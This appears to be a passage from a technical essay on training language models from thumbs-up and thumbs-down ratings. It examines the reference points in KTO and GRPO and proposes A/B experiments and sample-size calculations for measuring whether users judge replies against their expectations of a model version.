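Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on replies individually labeled desirable or undesirable, so a developer can apply it directly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues based the method in *KTO* (2024) on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

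A method for thumbs with a reference point might seem to account for users' expectations. Whether it does depends on how it defines the reference point. KTO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref:

r = log [π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)]

z₀ = the average of r over the replies that the current model would give to x

The quantity r, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call the implied reward, is positive if training has made the reply more likely. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

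for a desirable reply: λ_D × [1 − σ(β × (r − z₀))]

for an undesirable reply: λ_U × [1 − σ(β × (z₀ − r))]

The logistic function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The constants λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off.

With λ_D = 1 and β = 0.1, a desirable reply with r = 10 has a loss of about 0.35 when z₀ is 4. If training had instead raised r to about 10 for every reply, z₀ would also be about 10 and the loss would be about 0.5. Training therefore can't reduce the loss just by moving the model away from the frozen copy. It has to raise r more for desirable replies than for other replies.

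Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this reference point because they assumed people judge a reply relative to all the outputs the model might give. That resembles the advantage reading, but z₀ measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, not how good its replies are. If the frozen copy is the earlier version of the example model and the trained model is the later one, z₀ is about 1.0. If training had instead turned the later version into the earlier one, making the model worse, z₀ would be about 1.1. A user's expectation should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

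In practice, KTO uses an even rougher estimate. Sampling new replies is slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the reply to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. It uses the result for every example in the batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a person's reference point would also be biased, since people would give too much weight to outputs they had recently rated. The paper doesn't measure this bias.

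In KTO, a desirable label always pushes the reply's probability up and an undesirable one always pushes it down. The reference point z₀ affects only the strength of the push. If reply B has 11 thumbs-up and 9 thumbs-down from users of two versions, and the two kinds of label count equally, the net push is upward. KTO therefore has the same weakness as methods that treat clicks as labels of the right reply.

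Ethayarajh and colleagues' advice on unbalanced data could make this worse. They recommend setting the constants so that the desirable labels carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. If users became harder to please and the data came to contain three thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, each thumbs-up would count at least three times as much as a thumbs-down. The old thumbs-up on B would gain weight because users' expectations had risen, even though that rise had made them obsolete.

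### Does KTO's success show how users judge?

KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of replies, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. For one of the models, it did so even when the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. Removing z₀ lowered the score on a benchmark of school maths problems from 53.5 to 49.5, and on a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 49.0. Scores on two other benchmarks barely changed.

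These results show that the loss trains models well, but not that users compare a reply with everything the model might have said, because the experiments didn't vary what users expected. Most of the labels came from public collections of paired replies, and the researchers counted the preferred reply as desirable and the other as undesirable. The benefit of z₀ could also come from limiting how much the model learns from each example.

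Ethayarajh and colleagues took the general shape of their value function from experiments with monetary gambles, and they write that it is almost certainly different from how people judge writing. By default, they weight desirable and undesirable labels equally, which leaves out people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) revise KTO and several related methods by adding another part of prospect theory, the tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They argue that training on fresh replies works well partly because those replies resemble what people think the model can produce. Their variants update the frozen copy regularly and ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much. On instruction-following, models trained on fresh replies had 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of models trained on a fixed set of old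 ones. The new variants closed that gap using the old data.

They recognise that a user may base expectations on the previous version of the model instead of the current one. But they assume, without testing it, that people misjudge a model's outputs the way they misjudge gambles. Their variants also select which tokens to learn from without changing the ratings, so a thumbs-up based on outdated expectations is still treated as a thumbs-up.

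Some developers avoid the question by using labels with a fixed meaning. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies KTO to programs and labels each function by whether it passes automatic tests. For one small model, this improved results by 11.5% over ordinary KTO on a difficult coding benchmark. Replacing the tests with a language model's judgments, which found too many faults, lowered performance. The standard for passing a test stays the same as the model improves, so this work supports KTO with reliable labels but provides little evidence about KTO with thumbs ratings.

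### Subtracting a group average

A developer can also make the comparison without relying on users to do it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, generates several replies to the same prompt, scores each one and computes:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If the scores already measure quality relative to a user's expectation, subtracting their average removes a baseline for a second time. This does no harm when the expectation is the same for every score, because the average contains it too and the subtraction cancels it. Suppose replies A, B and C have qualities of 2, 5 and 9, which become −3.3, −0.3 and +3.7 after subtracting their average. If the user expected 3.3, the scores are −1.3, +1.7 and +5.7, and subtracting their average gives the same three numbers.

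Subtracting a separate estimate of the model's quality is riskier. If users of the later version have already subtracted 7.1 and the developer subtracts 7.1 again, the average update on fresh replies stays the same, but the standard deviation for C's preference rises from 0.7 to about 4.0. The developer would need about 34 times as many ratings to offset this increase.

With yes-or-no scores, GRPO's subtraction makes praise fade as the model improves, as COACH assumes people's praise does. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) calculates the weights before they are divided by the standard deviation. If a share p of the replies succeed, each success gets a weight of 1 − p and each failure gets −p. At a success rate of 10%, the weights are +0.9 and −0.1, and at 90% they are +0.1 and −0.9. A test with a fixed standard can therefore produce strong praise early in training and strong blame late in training.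 The success of such methods is evidence that comparison helps training, but it doesn't show that people make comparisons when they click.

However, subtracting the average, as GRPO does, can't recover differences between replies that the clicks didn't record. If users of the earlier version give both B and C a thumbs-up, the two replies still have equal scores afterward.

GRPO also needs scores for several replies to one prompt, and chat users usually rate only one, so a developer would have to get the scores from a reward model. If training on pooled clicks has made that model score B above the better reply D, subtracting the group's average won't change the order. In a group of these two, scores of +1.7 and +0.9 become +0.4 and −0.4, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.4 gives +1 and −1. The error then affects training as much as a correct ranking with a much larger gap would.

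Cao and colleagues show that training with group averages can use old replies without importance weights if the developer also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. Each reply's penalised score is its reward minus β × log [π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)]. At the best policy under this penalty, every reply has the same penalised score, because better replies are more probable and so have a larger penalty. Subtracting the group's average then leaves zero for every reply, so the model stops changing, however often each reply appears in the old data.

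The same subtraction would remove an expectation shared by the whole group, even if it were years out of date. But the developer would need several replies to the same prompt, scored with numbers instead of thumbs by users with the same expectation. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for this method also requires the old data to cover the replies of every policy that training might consider. Ordinary chat logs, with at most one click on most prompts, meet none of these conditions.

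## Experiments and records that could tell the readings apart

How much these problems affect real training depends on k, the weight users give to their expectations. A company could estimate k by changing what users are accustomed to while keeping the reply the same.

### The same reply after different histories

Suppose a company randomly assigns volunteers to use either the earlier or the later version of the model for a month, without telling them which one they have. At the end of the month, everyone enters the same prompt, gets a stored copy of reply B, and must click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

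People differ in taste, so suppose individual scores vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the fixed standard is 6 and the groups expect 3.3 and 7.1, the formula for the click score predicts these shares of thumbs-up:

| k | After a month with the earlier version | After a month with the later version |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (assimilation) | 20% | 36% |
| 0 (absolute) | 31% | 31% |
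| 0.5 (partial contrast) | 57% | 22% |
| 1 (fully relative) | 80% | 15% |

Equal shares of likes would fit both the label reading and the reward reading. A smaller share after the stronger version would mean contrast, and a larger share would mean assimilation.

To find k, the researchers would need the gap, stored replies of different quality rated by independent judges, and the quality each user expected before reading. The gap alone isn't enough because thumbs aren't measured in points of quality. If raising the quality by one point changes the share of thumbs-up as much as lowering the expectation by two points, k is 0.5.

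Finding contrast would still not prove that clicks equal advantages. The researchers could test that by adding a prompt that the later version handles badly, with a stored reply that is better than its usual answers to that prompt but worse than its average across all prompts. At k = 1, most users who knew how the model did on such prompts would click thumbs-up, while most who knew only its overall level would click thumbs-down.

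A month with a strong model may also raise people's standards for every chatbot. The researchers could tell half of each group that the stored reply came from an unfamiliar program. If those halves still rated it differently, at least part of the gap would come from a change in general standards rather than from expectations of this model.

The main weakness is that the researchers choose the prompt. Someone who doesn't need the answer may judge it less by whether it solves a problem, which would make k look larger than it is in ordinary use.

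### Upgrading some users before others

A live test can use people's own prompts. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, warn that the effect of a change during an A/B test doesn't always predict its effect once users have adapted. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a design from that paper that measures the adaptation. One group keeps the old version, a second gets the new version at the start, and a third switches to it later. After the switch, the second and third groups are using the same version at the same time, but the third has less experience with it.

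If users of each version come to expect its average quality within a month, the average scores will be:

| k | Still on the earlier version | Upgraded today | Upgraded a month ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −3.375 | +0.425 | +1.375 |
| 0 | −2.7 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.35 | +2.45 | +0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | +3.8 | 0 |

The upgrade initially adds 3.8 points whatever the value of k. After a month, the gain over the earlier version is 3.8 × (1 − k), so k is the fraction of the initial gain that fades. A gain that stays the same means absolute judgment, and one that grows means assimilation. The formula is exact for scores but not for clicks, and the estimate of k understates contrast if expectations take longer than a month to catch up.

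A company that has released past versions in stages, with users randomly assigned to each stage, may already have the records for this comparison. Records of people who chose when to switch are less useful, because early adopters may rate differently from everyone else.

Sadeghi and colleagues at Microsoft propose a simpler method with two groups. They subtract the other group's change between two periods from the upgraded group's change. In a simulated 14-day test whose effect faded at a known rate, the standard error of the estimated rate was 0.052 with two groups and 2.107 with staggered switching, which had to divide the same users among 14 groups.

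With the two-group method, the gain can shrink even though nobody's expectations have changed, for example if students return in September with prompts on which the upgrade helps less. Staggered switching avoids this problem by comparing people during the same week, so the season affects both groups.

### Other reasons for a gain to fade

Clicks can fade for reasons unrelated to quality. Sadeghi and colleagues recount a test on the msn.com homepage that replaced a link to Outlook.com with one to the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, then dropped rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people kept clicking because they expected to reach Outlook.com, and stopped once they learned the link had changed.

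In another Microsoft test, an application showed some users a special page about its new features the first time they opened it after an update. Views of the regular page fell by about 5% in the first three days, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second and third weeks. Sadeghi and colleagues treat the early change as users learning. But the special page appeared only once, so its effect would have shrunk even if nobody had learned anything. A welcome message for a new chatbot could have a similar effect on clicks.

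**Novelty** is harder to separate from expectation, because users may tire of a cheerful new tone. Researchers could test for this by occasionally giving upgraded users a stored reply from the old version. At k = 1, reply B would score +1.7 just after the upgrade and −2.1 a month later. If users had only tired of the new tone, their ratings of the old reply should not fall.

**Changed prompts** can alter the quality of the replies. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, had 1,893 people try to reproduce a picture with an image generator. Those with DALL-E 3 came closer than those with the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model, within a session of at most 25 minutes.

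If chat users adapt in this way, the gain from an upgrade would grow, which could look like assimilation. The gain would shrink if users moved on to harder tasks. Suppose k is 0, but harder prompts lower the later version's average quality from 7.1 to 6.2 over the month. The gain then falls from 3.8 to 2.9, and a developer who didn't account for the harder prompts would estimate k at 0.9 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.24.

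To fix this, the developer can run prompts from both weeks through the same version and have judges rate the replies without knowing which week each prompt came from. The developer also needs to keep hidden instructions the same. In one of Jahani and colleagues' groups, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, which removed 58% of the improvement.

**Users who leave** can make a version look better. Suppose half the users of the earlier version give a thumbs-up to 20% of its replies and the other half to 5%. If 40% of the second half leave, the average rises from 12.5% to 14.4%, although nobody has changed their mind. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that tests can include missing users by counting them as zero, where a zero makes sense. That works for thumbs-up per user, but a zero for thumbs-down would make someone who left in disgust look content.

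Fatigue should affect the newly upgraded and long-upgraded groups about equally if everyone has used the chatbot for the same total time. Counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down separately would also help distinguish fatigue from contrast, because fatigue would make both rarer, while contrast would reduce thumbs-up and increase thumbs-down.

### Asking about quality and expectations separately

After a click, the chatbot could ask how good the reply was and whether it was better or worse than the user expected. The most informative users are those who give one favorable answer and one unfavorable answer. Someone who found a reply poor but better than expected would click thumbs-down at k = 0 and thumbs-up at k = 1. Someone who found it good but worse than expected would do the opposite.

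After each task, Morabito and colleagues asked people whether the model had met their expectations, but they didn't ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to compare with the answer. That would be easy to add, though the answers could be misleading. People who like a reply may answer both questions favourably without thinking about them separately. Their rating of the reply's quality may also depend on what they expected, which is the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

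It would be safer to ask users how good they expect the reply to be before it appears, and to have outside judges rate its quality. Even then, the question might lead users to compare the reply with their expectations when they otherwise wouldn't have. To check for this, the company could ask only a random subset of users and see whether their clicks differ from everyone else's.

### How many replies a test needs

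Rare clicks make live tests expensive. In Han and colleagues' work at Meta, about 0.1% of replies received a heart. Suppose a developer wants to detect a 10% relative change, from p₁ = 0.001 to p₂ = 0.0011, with an 80% chance of success (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual formula for the number of replies in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

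The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates:

n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001099) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 1.6 million

This is enough to compare two groups with different histories during the same week. The two-group upgrade test needs more, because it asks whether the difference between the groups has changed over time. It has four cells, one for each group in each period, and random variation in all four adds to the uncertainty. If every rate is close to 0.1% and the change is again 0.01 percentage points:

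n = 7.84 × 4 × 0.000999 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 3.1 million per cell

That makes about 12.5 million replies in total. A test with 1 million prompts per group, the size used in Han and colleagues' calculations, would detect a 10% change in hearts only about 59% of the time. Finding out whether their 28% rise later shrank by half would take about 1.8 million replies per cell.

These figures, like Han and colleagues' calculation, treat every reply as independent, although one user may rate several. If each user contributes ten replies and the correlation between clicks from the same user is 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the simple comparison needs 2.4 million replies per group. With the same correlation, the p-value for Meta's smaller rise in hearts, 9.7%, would be about 0.08 instead of 0.034. But following the same people over both periods can reduce the number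 needed, because each person's usual habits partly cancel out.

The test needs far fewer messages when users react more often. Users liked about 3.4% of the small BlenderBot 3 model's messages, and at that rate, detecting a 10% relative change takes about 47,000 messages per group.

A study in which everyone must rate reply B would need even fewer people. With the shares predicted above, detecting k = 0.5 would take about 27 people per group, and detecting an effect as small as k = 0.1 would take about 730. But people may not apply the same standard to a required rating as to a voluntary click, so a company would need both kinds of test. If expectations affected voluntary clicks but not required ratings, they would probably be influencing who clicks rather than how people judge the reply.

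### Records to keep in the meantime

Until someone measures k, developers can keep the information they would need to correct users' clicks later. Each example that Han and colleagues used to train their reward model contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and whether the reply received a heart. The examples did not include the model version or the user's past experience with the chatbot.

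Recording the version takes almost no effort, and the version may be impossible to reconstruct years later. A useful history would also include how many replies the user had seen from that version, which version they had used before, and whether the chatbot had asked for the rating.

Linking a rating to the user's past use raises a privacy problem. Anthropic, for example, says it detaches rated conversations from user IDs before using them. A developer could store a range, such as "100 to 500 replies seen", instead of a full history. Even a complete log would leave out advertising and experience with rival chatbots, so it could only approximate what the user expected.

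If the records include the model version, a developer can give each version its own **intercept**, a constant that the reward model adds to every score from that version's users. In the earlier example, pooled scores put B above the better reply D. Users of the later version gave B −2.1, while users of the earlier version gave it +1.7, so the later users are 3.8 points stricter. Adding 3.8 to D's score of +0.9 gives 4.7, which puts D above B's 1.7.

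This correction works only if the two versions give some identical or very similar replies. Suppose the earlier version gave only A, with a score of −4, and the later one only C, with a score of +3. We could not tell how much of the 7-point gap came from better replies and how much from more generous users, so the intercept might include a real improvement. The correction also assumes that everyone using a version is equally strict, although people who upgraded yesterday may expect less than those who upgraded months ago. Separate intercepts for different levels of experience would help, but each would need its own data.

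A more cautious developer could compare replies only with others from the same version. If the users of that version share an expectation, that expectation shifts all their scores equally, so C, D and B stay in the right order at any value of k.

Comparing only replies from the same model version discards data. If five versions have supplied equal numbers of clicks, only about a fifth of all possible pairs of rated replies come from the same version. A new release starts with no such pairs, and comparisons within a version can't show whether it is better than the last one. They also assume that the users who rated each reply had similar expectations, which may not hold if one reply is popular with newcomers and another with regular users.

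### Side-by-side choices and written feedback

When users choose between two replies to the same prompt, a standard that applies equally to both doesn't affect the choice, so users would pick D over B whatever the value of k. But the developer has to generate a second reply, and the user has to read it. The choice also doesn't show whether either reply was good enough, though a "neither" button could.

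Expectations can affect the choice again if users recognise the models by their style. Suppose a user recognises both versions and expects a quality of 7.1 from the later one and 3.3 from the earlier one. If their replies have qualities of 8 and 7, the later version's lead at k = 0.5 is 1 − 0.5 × (7.1 − 3.3) = −0.9, so the user picks the worse reply. Testing versions with similar styles would reduce this risk, and randomising the order would prevent one version from always setting the expectation for the other.

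Written feedback could show which standard a user applied. A user who writes "The formula returns an error" is judging the reply against what the task needs, while one who writes "you usually explain the steps" is comparing it with the model's past replies. Few users write comments, though, and Sharma and colleagues found that people often struggle to explain what is wrong. Their interviewees' comments were almost entirely about fixing a particular output, so many would not mention what the user had expected.

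Sharma and colleagues also built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that lets users attach comments to highlighted passages and can prompt them to clarify vague complaints. In a study with 20 people, participants gave more frequent and better feedback with it than with ChatGPT. But they had agreed to spend at least 20 minutes on each writing task, and the tasks depended on personal information the model didn't have. People with a quick question may not make that effort.

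Developers can train on comments without first turning them into scores. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, training on casual comments like a user's raised a model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to 32.8%, and training on comments like a professional reviewer's raised it to 35.3%. But when the researchers included praise for being concise, replies kept getting shorter and training became unstable. GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments, so they couldn't reflect what a person had come to expect from months of using the model.
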